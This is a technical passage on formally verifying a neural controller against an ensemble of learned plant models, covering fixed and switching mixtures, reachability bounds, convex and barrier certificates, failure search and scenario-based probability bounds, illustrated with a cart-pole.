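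With five members and four state variables, the share of members inside the ellipsoid is no use for setting r. Unless all five predictions lie in a common three-dimensional slice of the space, each is at exactly r = 2, because dividing by M when computing the covariance gives each a squared distance of M − 1, which is 4 here. Any smaller ellipsoid therefore excludes all five members. The ellipsoid at r = 2 contains the hull and has about 34 times its volume. With more members, a share below 100% can leave some of them out, and a proof for that ellipsoid may then not cover all the fixed members.

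The ellipsoid is smoother than the hull, but it extends past the most extreme predictions, and a larger r extends it further. This can help if the engineer suspects that the real plant lies outside the hull. Verifiers usually let the next state be any point in the box or ellipsoid at every step, so both are enlarged versions of the varying mixture.

### When the plant justifies a fixed reading

A fixed reading suits a plant with a single unknown constant. On a heavy cart, for example, a uniform pole's angular acceleration is inversely proportional to its length. If one member behaves like a 0.5-metre pole and another like a 1-metre pole, their equal-weight mixture behaves almost exactly like a 0.67-metre pole, because the average of 1/0.5 and 1/1 is 1.5, which is about 1/0.67. If the engineer knows only that the pole is between 0.5 and 1 metre long, the fixed mixture covers every possible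 length, while the fixed-member reading covers only the two extremes.

Wear and changes of load require a varying reading because they alter the plant during the run. *Polynomial Norms* gives the example of a drone in the wind, where modelling error makes the dynamics uncertain and the wind makes them change over time.

A plant can follow the same law at every step and still resemble different members in different regions, so knowing that the plant doesn't change over time isn't enough to justify a fixed reading. One member may be the most accurate when the pole is nearly upright and another when it swings fast. Training networks from random starts gives no reason to expect the same weights to be right everywhere.

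In the two-matrix example, a plant that does not change over time can follow exactly the path that made switching unsafe. Let the plant be a mixture with weight y²/(x² + y²) on member 1, and let the origin stay fixed. Its next state is (cy³/(x² + y²), cx³/(x² + y²)), which depends continuously on the current state. From (0, 1), all the weight is on member 1, so the plant goes to (c, 0). There, all the weight is on member 2, so the plant goes to (0, c²).

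The same construction works in general. If a run of the varying mixture reaches an unsafe state without visiting any state twice, an unchanging plant can produce the same run by always applying, at each of these states, the weights that the adversary chose there. If a state does occur twice, the part of the run between the two occurrences can be cut out. The shorter run still ends in an unsafe state, as long as the unsafe set is the same at every step. An engineer who knows only that the plant is unchanging and somewhere in the hull at every state and action therefore needs a proof for the varying mixture. Requiring the weights to vary continuously with the state makes no difference, since a run visits only finitely many states and a continuous function can take any values at them. To rule out some of these plants, the engineer would need a limit on how quickly the weights change with the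 state.

A similar result holds for robust Markov decision processes, where the probabilities of the next state are uncertain. A static adversary must choose the same probabilities every time the same state and action recur, while a dynamic adversary can choose differently each time. If the choices at different states and actions are independent, and the controller looks only at the current state, the dynamic adversary can do no more harm than the static one. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes the original version of this result, by Iyengar (2005). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, mentions a similar result for the probability of reaching a given set of states, which is closer to a safety question.

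Independence is essential here. Grand-Clément (2026), a longer introduction also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with two places and a reward for staying put. One model always sends the system to the first place, and the other always sends it to the second. An adversary who alternates between the models keeps the system moving, so the total reward is zero. Any constant choice, including a constant mixture of the two models, gives a positive reward. If the adversary could choose separately for each place, a single fixed model could send the system to the other place at every step, and the total reward would again be zero.

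The equivalence also fails if the controller has memory. Such a controller can use the first few steps to work out which plant it is running on, then act accordingly. Grand-Clément shows that this kind of learning can help against an adversary who must commit to one model, but not against one who sees the current state and can choose again at every step. The varying readings can therefore be too pessimistic about an adaptive controller, because under them it gains nothing from what it has learned about the plant.

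### What the larger readings cost

The larger readings ignore the fact that the modeller is uncertain about something constant. How much this enlarges the worst case depends on the closed loop. Suppose two members have the closed loops 0.9x + 1 and 0.9x − 1, and the state starts at 0. All four readings then have the same worst case, a push in the same direction at every step, which takes the state to 8.8 after 20 steps.

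A controller that overcorrects could instead give the closed loops −0.9x + 1 and −0.9x − 1. A constant push then largely cancels itself out from step to step, and under the fixed readings the state never exceeds 1 in size. An adversary who reverses the push at every step again gets it to 8.8. With a safety limit of 2, the controller passes on every fixed mixture but fails under switching. That failure is a false alarm if the unknown push is constant, but it is real if the push depends on the state and always points towards zero.

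Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes*, illustrate the difference with a car that moves at 1 metre per second and has an uncertain turning rate between −π/2 and π/2 radians per second. If the rate is constant, the car faces its original direction after one second only if it drives straight. If the rate can change, the car can turn left for half a second and then right for half a second, both at the maximum rate, and end up facing its original direction but 37 centimetres to the side. A verifier that treats the rate as variable has to check that this space is clear, even if the car's steering has a constant bias and could never make the manoeuvre.

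The larger readings also contain far more cases. Five members over 20 steps give 5 runs from each initial state if the member is fixed, and about 95 trillion sequences if it can switch at every step, so a verifier has to handle the sequences as a set. Fixed mixtures are also hard to check. Vlassis and Jungers prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether every fixed mixture of a set of matrices is stable, so no known algorithm does this efficiently in all cases. They cite the same result for varying mixtures.

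An engineer can also choose a reading between the fixed and varying ones. A cart that might pick up a load once during a run needs at most one switch, which leaves 385 sequences instead of 95 trillion. A motor that warms up over several minutes will hardly change in 0.4 seconds, so letting the weights change slightly at each step would be enough. Such limits need a physical justification, and they must allow for differences between regions as well as changes over time. A cart-pole that swings from one region to another within 0.4 seconds may resemble several members in turn, even if its motor and load have not changed.

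## Running the verification on members and their combinations

If the plant is assumed to follow one fixed member, an engineer solves one reachability problem per member. Verification takes more work if the plant can mix members or switch between them, because it can then reach states that no member reaches alone.

### One member at a time

The procedure for fixed members is a loop inside a loop:

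1. Connect the controller to member m, which gives the closed loop Fₘ(x) = fₘ(x, π(x)).
2. Take the set of allowed initial states as R₀.
3. From Rₜ, bound the actions that the controller can output, then bound the next states that the member can predict for those states and actions. The result is Rₜ₊₁.
4. Record the distance from Rₜ₊₁ to the nearest unsafe state, and repeat step 3 up to the horizon.
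5. Start again from R₀ with the next member.

At each step, the union of the five sets contains every state the loop can reach if the plant is one of the members throughout. The controller passes if this union never touches the unsafe set, which is the same as passing on each member separately. The margin is the smallest recorded distance (0.3 for the cart-pole). The true margin on the members is at least that large because the sets are over-approximations.

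Step 3 is the hard part. Bounding the actions and the next states separately discards the information about which action goes with which state, which is why the intervals in the toy loop grew to [−20, 2]. Linear bounds and Taylor models both keep some of that information.

### Linear bounds on one neuron

CROWN, the method at the core of the α,β-CROWN verifier, encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines. Combining the lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the network's input that bound its output from below and above.

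In the toy loop, x′ = x − ReLU(x − 1), with x in [0, 2]. The neuron's input z = x − 1 lies in [−1, 1]. On that range, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the line through its two end points, and at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting the upper line gives x′ ≥ x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. Substituting the lower line gives x′ ≤ x − α(x − 1), which is at most 2 − α. Setting α = 1 gives the exact range, [0, 1], while α = 0 gives an upper bound of 2, the same as in the interval calculation. The α in the verifier's name refers to such slopes, which the software adjusts to tighten the final bound.

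### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval, called the remainder, that contains the polynomial's approximation error. *POLAR-Express*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, propagates Taylor models through a network one layer at a time. At each layer, the software multiplies the incoming models by the weights and adds the biases. It then approximates each activation function by a polynomial over the range of its input, bounds the error, and substitutes the input's Taylor model into that polynomial.

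The verification approximates ReLU with Bernstein polynomials, which blend the function's values at evenly spaced points. When the input range includes zero, such a polynomial p is never below ReLU, and the gap between them is largest at zero, where it equals p(0). Lowering the polynomial by half that gap therefore leaves a remainder of ±p(0)/2. On [−1, 1], the degree-1 polynomial is (z + 1)/2 and the degree-2 polynomial is (z + 1)²/4. After lowering, their remainders are ±1/4 and ±1/8, respectively.

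In the toy loop, degree 1 gives x′ = x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4, which lies in [0, 1.5]. Degree 2 gives x′ = x − x²/4 + 1/8 ± 1/8, which lies in [0, 1.25]. Both ranges are looser than the best linear bounds for this one step, but they don't get worse as the intervals did. Repeating the degree-1 calculation gives [0, 1.33] after two steps and [0, 1.05] after 20.

Shen and Chou combine the two methods. They keep the Taylor models linear or nearly so, so every model takes the same amount of memory and a graphics processor can handle many at once. They also force CROWN's two lines to have the same slope, because two parallel lines amount to a linear Taylor model. In the toy loop, this restriction loosens the bound from 1 to 1.5.

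Keeping track of dependence matters even more when state variables interact. Suppose a closed loop rotates a two-dimensional state by 45° and shrinks it by a factor of 0.8 at every step, starting from the square in which both coordinates are within ±1. After 20 steps, the true set is within ±0.012 in each coordinate. A verifier that encloses the set in a new upright box at every step multiplies the box's width by 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13, so after 20 steps its box extends to ±11.8. A linear Taylor model avoids this growth, called the wrapping effect, here by storing the product of the matrices and computing a box only at the end.

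### What current tools reach

Wu and colleagues reported the previous best results in 2024. They approximated each plant with a ReLU network that had two very small layers, and they trained controllers to be verifiable with α,β-CROWN. The table gives the number of steps they verified from every allowed initial state, and the best result among six existing training methods.

| System | State variables | Neurons per plant layer | Steps verified | Best existing method |
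|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its lane | 3 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Car avoiding moving obstacles | 4 | 10 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 16 | 15 | 4 |

None of the existing methods reached the cart-pole's 20 steps on any system, so an engineer who trains a controller without planning for verification may not be able to verify it. The successful training method works partly by fitting the controller closely to one plant network, which tightens the bounds on that network. For an ensemble, the training would probably have to include the bounds on all the members. For every system except the first, Wu and colleagues also needed several controllers, each for a different part of the initial set.

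A verifier can treat the whole horizon as one deep network, or it can stop every few steps, enclose the reachable states in a box, and continue from that box. The whole-horizon method preserves more of the dependence between variables, but restarting from boxes is faster. For the lane-keeping car, 20 rounds of training with 20-step bounds took Wu and colleagues 186 seconds with the whole-horizon method and 25 seconds with restarts.

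Shen and Chou presented a much faster tool in July 2026. It bounded the motion of six coupled drones, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps in 0.2 seconds on a single graphics processor. The position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. The tool was less accurate on a robot arm with 40 state variables, where the range for one coordinate of the arm's tip was about twice as wide as in simulation. Splitting the initial set into 512 parts reduced this to 1.44 times as wide.

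Their speed test with a neural plant used an untrained network with three hidden layers of 96 units, over 10 steps. The tool was about 100 times faster than CROWN applied to all the steps jointly, but its sets were slightly larger. Long horizons remain difficult with a neural controller in a continuous-time loop. When the horizon grew fivefold, the typical volume of the reachable set rose from 1.9 to 18.6 times the volume found by sampling. The 18.6 figure excludes the runs whose sets became infinite. Splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of unstable runs from 42% to 24%.

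Wang and colleagues compared seven tools on neural controllers whose plants were known equations. Their own tool verified a system with four state variables over 10 control steps in less than a second. It took almost nine minutes to verify a drone with 12 state variables, which no other tool could verify. They also combined α,β-CROWN with a separate tool for the plant, passing only intervals between the two. That combination proved none of the benchmark properties, although α,β-CROWN's bounds on the controller alone are fairly tight.

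Each of these experiments used a single plant model, so checking one controller against every member of an ensemble would combine existing methods in a way the experiments did not test. For the cart-pole, which has four state variables and small networks, five verification runs of 20 steps would probably take seconds. Members with the same architecture differ only in their weights, so a graphics processor could handle them together. It is harder to predict whether the bounds would be tight enough.

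### Why mixtures need their own check

Even if all five runs succeed, a mixture of the members can still fail, as the mean plant does in the tent example, because each run evaluates its member only at states that member reaches. The mean plant reaches 0, where the two tent members predict 6 and 4, both unsafe, but neither member's own run reaches 0. Taking the hull of the members' reachable sets at each step doesn't reveal the failure either, because at the second step the hull is [−1, 1] while the mean plant is at 5.

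Treating the weights of a fixed mixture as extra inputs to the network makes exact verification harder. The next state is then Σₘ λₘFₘ(x), in which every term multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown prediction. This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the weights for given predictions and linear in the predictions for given weights, but not linear in both at once. Exact methods, however, rely on a ReLU network being made of linear pieces. Feeding the state back also raises the degree, so that even with linear members, the state after 20 steps is a polynomial of degree 20 in the weights.

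A verifier can enclose the product of a weight and a prediction between planes. If the weight's range has width w and the prediction's has width v, the standard planes can be off by as much as wv/4. Dividing the weight's range into ten equal parts reduces this error to a tenth. But five members have four free weights, and covering all the possible combinations takes 715 cells of width 0.1, each of which needs its own 20-step run.

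The products become smaller when the mixture is written as F̄(x) + Σₘ (λₘ − 1/M)(Fₘ(x) − F̄(x)), where F̄ is the mean of the members. The weights then multiply only the members' deviations from the mean, so the error shrinks as those deviations shrink.

### Enclosing the hull at every step

Varying mixtures are easier to enclose because, whatever the weights, the next state lies in the convex hull of the members' predictions. The verifier can therefore bound each member's predictions over all of Rₜ and let Rₜ₊₁ be any convex set that contains all five bounds. Over 20 steps this requires 100 one-step calculations, however many switching sequences the adversary could choose.

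The result can be very loose. The new set includes averages of member 1's prediction at one state and member 2's prediction at another, but the plant is only in one state at a time. And the hull of five Taylor models is not a Taylor model, so a simple implementation encloses it in a box, which loses the state's dependence on the initial state and brings back the wrapping effect. If all five members were the 45° rotation above, the box would still grow to ±11.8, even though the members agree perfectly.

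It is usually better to verify the mean plant with an added disturbance. At each step, the disturbance can take any value in a box containing every deviation Fₘ(x) − F̄(x) for x in Rₜ. Enlarging that box by ε would allow for a plant outside the hull. The Taylor model then follows the mean plant, and only the disturbance accumulates. Suppose the mean is the 45° rotation and each coordinate deviates by at most δ. If the verifier boxes the accumulated disturbance at every step, it reaches ±82δ after 20 steps. If the verifier instead stores each step's disturbance with the matrices that have since acted on it, the total is only ±5.9δ. Wang and colleagues use the same idea between the layers of a controller and call it symbolic remainders.

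### One convex set for all members

The engineer can also cover varying mixtures without following any trajectories. Suppose every member's closed loop maps a convex set of states S into itself, meaning that Fₘ(x) is in S for every x in S and every m. Then every varying mixture also maps S into itself.

To prove this, take any state x in S and any weights. By assumption, F₁(x), …, F_M(x) are all in S. The mixture sends x to a weighted average of these points. Since S is convex, it contains this average, so the next state is in S. The same argument applies at every later step, whatever weights the adversary picks.

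If S contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, the controller is safe for all time under all four readings. The engineer needs only M checks, none of which involves weights. Each one tests whether a network maps every input in S to an output in S, which is a standard verification problem.

The members don't have to be linear. A proof based on trajectories that switch between members can miss states that only a mixture reaches, but these checks cover every state in S. In the tent example, the safe interval [−3, 3] correctly fails the check because one member maps 0 to 6.

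If S is not convex, a combination of members can take the state out of S even when each member maps S into itself. For example, both tent members map the set {−1, 1, 2} into itself, but their mean maps 2 to 0, which is outside the set. If the adversary can only switch between members, the next state is always one member's prediction, so S can have any shape.

Checking only the members never rejects a set that would pass for the varying mixture, because each member is itself a mixture. The difficulty is finding a suitable S, which may not exist. For a finite horizon, a sequence of convex sets S₀, …, S₂₀ is enough if every member maps each set into the next. The step-by-step enclosure described above constructs such a sequence.

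### Barriers in continuous time

In continuous time, Fₘ(x) is a velocity instead of a next state, and the convexity requirement no longer applies. A barrier function B assigns each state a number that is at most 0 at every initial state and positive at every unsafe state. If B never increases along a run, the run cannot reach an unsafe state.

Along trajectories of member m, B changes at the rate ∇B(x)·Fₘ(x), which the engineer must prove is never positive. For a mixture with weights λₘ, the rate is ∇B(x)·Σₘ λₘFₘ(x) = Σₘ λₘ(∇B(x)·Fₘ(x)). This is a weighted average of the members' rates, so it is never positive either. This holds because the condition is linear in the dynamics, and the set where B ≤ 0 can have any shape.

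For example, suppose a drone flies near a round tree of radius r, with its position p measured from the centre of the trunk, and let B(p) = r² − |p|². The safe positions surround the tree, so they don't form a convex set. The condition requires that, close to the tree, the drone's velocity has no component towards the centre. If one member predicts that the drone will go left around the trunk and the other predicts that it will go right, both satisfy the condition, and so does every weighted average of their velocities.

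In discrete time the plant moves in steps, and the midpoint between two safe next states may lie inside the tree. The cart-pole's members predict 0.02-second steps, so its engineer needs the convex version. A continuous-time proof must also account for the controller's update rate. Wang and colleagues, like Shen and Chou, model an action that stays constant between updates, so the barrier condition must hold for that action as the state changes.

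### Separate and shared certificates

A set or function that proves safety in this way is called a certificate. An engineer can look for a separate certificate for each member, which proves safety under the fixed-member reading, or for one certificate that works for all members, which can also prove safety under the varying readings.

In the two-matrix example, member 1 sends (x, y) to (cy, 0) and member 2 sends it to (0, cx). Here c = 1.5, the initial state is (0, 1), and each coordinate has a limit of 2. Member 1 maps the rectangle |x| ≤ 1.5, |y| ≤ 1 into itself, and member 2 does the same for the rectangle |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1.5. Both rectangles contain the initial state and lie within the limit, so each member is safe on its own.

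The two certificates can't be merged into one. Their intersection fails because member 1 sends (0, 1), which is in both rectangles, to (1.5, 0), which is outside the intersection. Their union fails because member 1 sends (0, 1.5), which is in the second rectangle, to (2.25, 0), which is outside the union. No other set would work either, because any set that contains (0, 1) and that both members map into itself must also contain (1.5, 0), and therefore (0, 2.25), which is unsafe. When c is at most 1, the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1 is a shared certificate. Because the square is convex, it also covers every varying mixture.

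For fixed mixtures, the certificate can depend on the weights. With weight λ on member 1 and c = 1.5, it can be the rectangle |x| ≤ 1.5λ, |y| ≤ 1. The mixture sends (x, y) to (1.5λy, 1.5(1 − λ)x). The first coordinate stays within 1.5λ, and the second within 2.25λ(1 − λ), which is at most 0.5625. The state therefore stays in the rectangle, so every fixed mixture is safe, although no shared certificate exists. For neural members, finding a certificate that depends on the weights would reintroduce the products of weights and predictions.

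### Searching for a bad combination

When the bounds are too loose to prove anything, the engineer can search directly for a combination of members that makes the controller fail. This kind of search comes from methods for training robust controllers. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) introduced the RH-UCRL algorithm, which represents a model's uncertainty with a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. At every step, an adversary picks a number η between −1 and 1 for each coordinate, trying to minimise the controller's expected reward. The next state is μ + βησ, where β is the maximum number of standard deviations by which the adversary can move each coordinate from its mean.

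η acts like a second control input, so ordinary reinforcement learning can optimise it. Curi and colleagues train a neural network to choose it. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that, with a stated probability, the real dynamics stay within ±βσ of the mean at every state and action.

To test a finished controller, the engineer would replace the reward with the distance to the nearest unsafe state and also search over initial states. With five members, β = 2 is enough to include all their predictions, because none of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations from their mean. The resulting region is a box, so it also contains points outside the convex hull of the predictions. An adversary that outputs averaging weights instead of η stays inside the hull.

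In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) extend RH-UCRL to problems with a safety constraint. They point out that the adversary that most reduces the reward need not be the one that most reduces safety, so the usual method of optimising one adversary against the sum of the two objectives can fail. They instead subtract a large penalty whenever the constraint is violated. Their constraint applies to an expected total over a whole run, so a run could meet it and still be briefly unsafe. A verification search should therefore target the smallest distance at any step.

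An older approach, *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022), uses the plant model as the adversary. It alternates between improving the controller and adjusting the model to lower the controller's expected reward, while keeping the model accurate on the recorded transitions. The formulation does not restrict the model away from those transitions, so the model can leave the hull and might expose a failure that none of the five members reveals.

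All of these searches can find failures, but finding none does not prove that none exist. In the two-matrix example with c = 1.5, let λ₁ and λ₂ be the weights on member 1 at the first two steps. Starting from (0, 1), the second coordinate after two steps is 2.25λ₁(1 − λ₂). A gradient search that begins with equal weights raises λ₁ and lowers λ₂ until it reaches the unsafe value of 2.25. If it begins at λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, both derivatives are zero, so the search stops immediately without finding the failure. Restarting from other weights solves the problem here, but five members and 20 steps give 80 free weights, and no number of restarts can rule out a missed failure.

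### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier proves the property under the fixed-member reading only if all five members pass. The proof also depends on the software being correct. Wang and colleagues found that reachable sets computed by CORA, an established tool, did not contain simulated runs of the same system, and CORA's developers confirmed a bug. The engineer can catch many such errors with little effort by simulating a few thousand runs on each member and checking that they stay inside the computed sets.

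A refutation is a specific run that anyone can replay. It consists of an initial state, a member and the resulting path to an unsafe state. Such a run on a single member refutes all four readings, because they all include the fixed members. If the run switches between members or mixes them, the engineer must also record the member or weights used at each step, and any proof for fixed members remains valid. Searching for a failure usually takes less computation than proving safety, so it makes sense to search first.

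Each member is only a candidate model of the plant, so a failure on one doesn't show that the real plant would fail. To check, the engineer can record new data from the plant near the states in the failing run. If the plant behaves differently from the member there, retraining the ensemble on the new data may remove the failure. If the data support the member, the controller needs to change.

The result is undecided if the over-approximation of the reachable set overlaps the unsafe set but nobody has found a failing run. Splitting the initial set is a good next step. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, splitting it into eight parts reduced the volume of the computed reachable set by 70% and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The engineer can then focus the search for failures on the parts that remain unproved. If some parts are still undecided after that, a proof may be possible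 for a smaller initial set or a shorter horizon. If four members pass and the fifth is undecided, the result for the ensemble is undecided.

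## What follows when every member passes

Once the verifier has passed all 5 members of the cart-pole ensemble, the controller is certain to keep these five networks out of the unsafe set for 20 steps, from every allowed initial state, with a margin of 0.3, provided the software is correct. This result does not depend on the real cart. To conclude anything about the real cart, the engineer has to assume something about how it relates to the members.

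The most favourable assumption, other than that the real plant is one of the members, is that the plant and the members are independent draws from the same distribution over dynamics. Under this assumption, five passes count as five successful trials of the controller, and running it on the real plant is a sixth trial.

### The plant as a sixth draw

Let p be the probability that the controller fails on a random draw, and suppose the engineer chose the controller before training the members. All M members then pass with probability (1 − p)^M. If p is 50%, five members all pass only 3% of the time, so five passes are strong evidence against that value. If p is 20%, they all pass 33% of the time, so five passes are only weak evidence against it.

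The usual convention rules out every p for which the chance of M passes is below 5%. The largest remaining p is 1 − 0.05^(1/M), which is 45% for 5 members, 26% for 10, 5% for 59 and 1% for 299.

The 95% confidence means that, whatever p is, an engineer who repeats the test with new draws will state a bound below the true p at most 5% of the time. The 45% is therefore the largest p that the test doesn't rule out at that confidence level, not the probability that the cart will fail. Calculating that probability requires a prior on p. If every value of p was equally plausible before the test, the chance that the cart will fail, given five passes, is 1 in 7, or about 14%.

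Even without a prior, the engineer can bound the chance that a controller passes on all five members and then fails on the plant. This chance is p(1 − p)⁵, which is at most 6.7% for any p. The bound is low mainly because bad controllers rarely pass. When p is 45%, only about 1 controller in 20 passes on all five members, but 45% of those then fail on the plant.

The same reasoning works when some members fail. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) look for the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures in M trials would still have a given chance, such as 5%. One failure in five trials gives a bound of 66%. An engineer who wants a 5% bound needs 93 members if one failure is allowed, instead of 59 if none is. Dietrich and colleagues tested fresh simulated runs against estimated reachable sets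 and allowed the bound only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. At that level, a test with 10 fresh runs could bound the failure probability no lower than 87%.

### The scenario approach

In control engineering, this calculation is the simplest case of the scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi introduced in the mid-2000s. The engineer replaces the infinite set of possible plants with N random samples, called scenarios, and chooses the best design that works on all of them. The theory bounds the probability that the design fails on a new scenario.

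*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives the standard bound for convex problems. With n design variables, the chance that the failure probability exceeds ε is at most Σᵢ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), where i runs from 0 to n − 1 and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. For n = 1 this reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the same expression as for M passes.

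The ensemble's margin is the largest number that doesn't exceed any member's own margin, so it is a design with one variable. With 95% confidence, then, at most 45% of draws have a margin below the ensemble's 0.3. The plant and the five members are also six draws, each equally likely to have the smallest margin, so the plant's margin is below all five members' margins with probability 1/6. These results cover the size of the margin as well as the pass, and they take no extra work.

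The number of scenarios needed for a given bound doesn't depend on how complicated the plant is. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) applies the approach to models with discrete states and random parameters. The required number of samples didn't depend on the number of states or parameters, although tight upper and lower bounds took several thousand. Likewise, 59 passes give a 5% bound for either a cart-pole or a drone with 12 state variables.

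### Where the plant falls relative to the members

A proof for mixtures of ensemble members covers the plant only if the plant's next state lies among the members' predictions. Whether it does depends heavily on the dimension of the state.

The earlier result for a new member also applies to the plant, so in any single coordinate the plant's next state falls outside the range of M members with probability 2/(M + 1), or one third for 5 members. The cart-pole has four coordinates. If they vary independently, the next state falls inside all four ranges, and so inside the outer box, with probability (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. If they all rise and fall together, the probability is about 67%.

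The hull is smaller than the box. The next states predicted by five members span at most four dimensions, so in a system with five or more state variables, such as a drone with 6 or 12, their hull is flat and has zero volume. If a new model's next state follows a continuous distribution, it lies outside the hull with probability 1.

In the cart-pole's four dimensions, a hull with any volume needs at least five corners, so five members are just enough. Of the six points made up of the members' predictions and the plant's next state, at most one lies inside the hull of the others. All six draws have the same chance of being that point, so the plant's next state is in the members' hull with probability at most 1/6. In general, with d state variables and M members, it is outside the hull with probability at least (d + 1)/(M + 1).

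| Members | Failure probability that passes leave possible | One coordinate outside the range | Next state outside the hull, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 33% | at least 83% |
| 10 | 26% | 18% | at least 45% |
| 59 | 5% | 3.3% | at least 8.3% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.7% | at least 1.7% |

The convex hull of five members' predictions usually misses even the centre of the distribution they come from. In four dimensions, if that distribution is symmetric about its centre, the probability of a miss is 15/16. Measured from the centre, the predictions are five vectors that satisfy exactly one linear relation a₁v₁ + … + a₅v₅ = 0, up to scaling. The centre is in the hull only if all five coefficients have the same sign. By symmetry, all 32 sign patterns are equally likely, and only two qualify.

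This is a case of Wendel's theorem. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026) give a new proof in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, assuming that flipping the sign of any of the vectors leaves the joint distribution unchanged and that no d of the vectors are linearly dependent. The probability that M members fail to enclose the centre equals the probability of fewer than d heads in M − 1 tosses of a fair coin. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) notes that an even chance of enclosing the centre takes 2d members, which is 8 for the cart-pole and 24 for a drone with 12 state variables. A 95% chance takes 14 members for the cart-pole.

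The cart-pole is somewhat easier than these numbers suggest. Over 0.02 seconds, the current velocities almost fully determine the new position and angle, so the members and the plant disagree mainly about the two new velocities. In those two dimensions, the hull of five members fails to contain the centre with probability 5/16, and fails to contain the plant with probability at least 1/2. Small disagreements in the other two coordinates still leave the plant outside the four-dimensional hull, but only by a small distance that a modest allowance for residual error can cover.

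The plant is probably outside the hull, but the controller is probably still safe on it. A mixture proof applies if the plant lies inside the hull at every step, but a controller can also be safe on a plant outside the hull. However, because the plant is probably outside, the claim that five members surround it can't justify a proof for varying mixtures.

### Reachable sets from sampled runs

Sampling has similar limits when engineers estimate a reachable set by simulating the loop from many random initial states and drawing a set around the end points. Guarantees for such methods usually bound the probability that a new run ends outside the set. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) set a stricter requirement that every reachable state lies within a distance r of the estimate and that the estimate extends no more than r beyond the reachable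 set.

In the worst case, reaching a target accuracy r provably takes at least about (e^(LT)R/r)ⁿ/2^(n+1) · log(1/(2δ)) runs. Here n is the number of state variables, T is the duration, R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set, and δ is the accepted chance of missing the target accuracy. L bounds how quickly the velocity of the state changes from one state to another, so the distance between two nearby runs can grow by at most a factor of e^(LT). With four state variables, r equal to a tenth of R, e^(LT) = 2 and δ = 5%, the bound is about 11,500 runs.

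Liu and colleagues also simulated robot arms. Their fitted error curves imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many random runs for an arm with 4 state variables, and about 65 times as many for one with 8. Choosing the initial states adversarially reduced these factors to about 7 and 23.

The cart-pole's verifier avoids this problem for initial states because it covers them all at once. But the ensemble is a sample of only five possible plants. The theorem concerns random starts in one system, so it doesn't apply directly, but the distinction between probability and distance does. Even after 299 passes, 1% of plants could still fail, and the passes don't limit how badly those plants behave, so one of them could send the cart off the end of the rail.

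### What the members are really draws from

For a deep ensemble, the favourable assumption is partly true. With the dataset fixed, each new random seed gives an independent draw from the distribution of networks that the training recipe produces. Five passes therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the controller would pass on at least 55% of the networks the engineer could train this way. This still holds when there is an entry test, as long as the distribution includes only networks that pass it.

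Some ensemble designs lose even that guarantee. A repulsion term makes each member depend on the others. A shared trunk also makes the members dependent, because an error in the trunk affects every head, so five heads on one trunk may be closer to one trial than to five. Members with deliberately different architectures can be independent, but they don't come from the same distribution.

The plant, however, does not come from the training recipe. In the earlier warming motor example, a controller could pass on 299 members that all predict about 0.9u and still fail every time on the hot motor. The 1% bound would be correct, but only for networks trained the same way.

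The assumption would be justified if the members were fair draws from a posterior that the engineer believed, but ordinary ensemble training doesn't produce such draws.

Physical sampling is a better way to satisfy the assumption. Suppose a factory makes many carts, and an engineer picks 59 at random, records data from each and trains a separate model for each. If the controller passes on all 59 models, the 5% bound applies to the next cart off the line, provided each model is accurate enough for its own cart. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, address this case for systems with discrete states. They learn a model of each sampled environment, with intervals for its unknown probabilities, and combine the uncertainty within each model and between environments into one guarantee for unseen environments. An ensemble trained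 on data from a single cart cannot learn how carts vary, because the data contain no such variation.

### Controllers trained on the members that test them

All these bounds also assume that the controller was chosen without looking at the members. Engineers often train a controller on the same ensemble that they later use to verify it, which makes the passes weaker evidence.

Suppose each plant adds an unknown push w to the state, the controller adds a constant correction u, and the result is safe if w + u is between −1 and 1. If w is uniformly distributed over an interval of length 3, every choice of u fails on at least a third of plants. A controller chosen in advance passes on all five random members at most 13% of the time. An engineer who sees the members first can find a passing u whenever all five pushes fit into an interval of length 2, which happens 46% of the time. Tuning u to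 the members therefore makes a pass about 3.5 times as likely, but the controller still fails on at least a third of plants.

Scenario theory accounts for tuning by counting the scenarios that shape the design. In convex problems, this count never exceeds the number of design variables, as *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) explains. With five scenarios and five variables, the upper bound on the failure probability rises to 99% at 95% confidence, and with six variables there is no bound. A neural controller has thousands of weights, and its training isn't convex.

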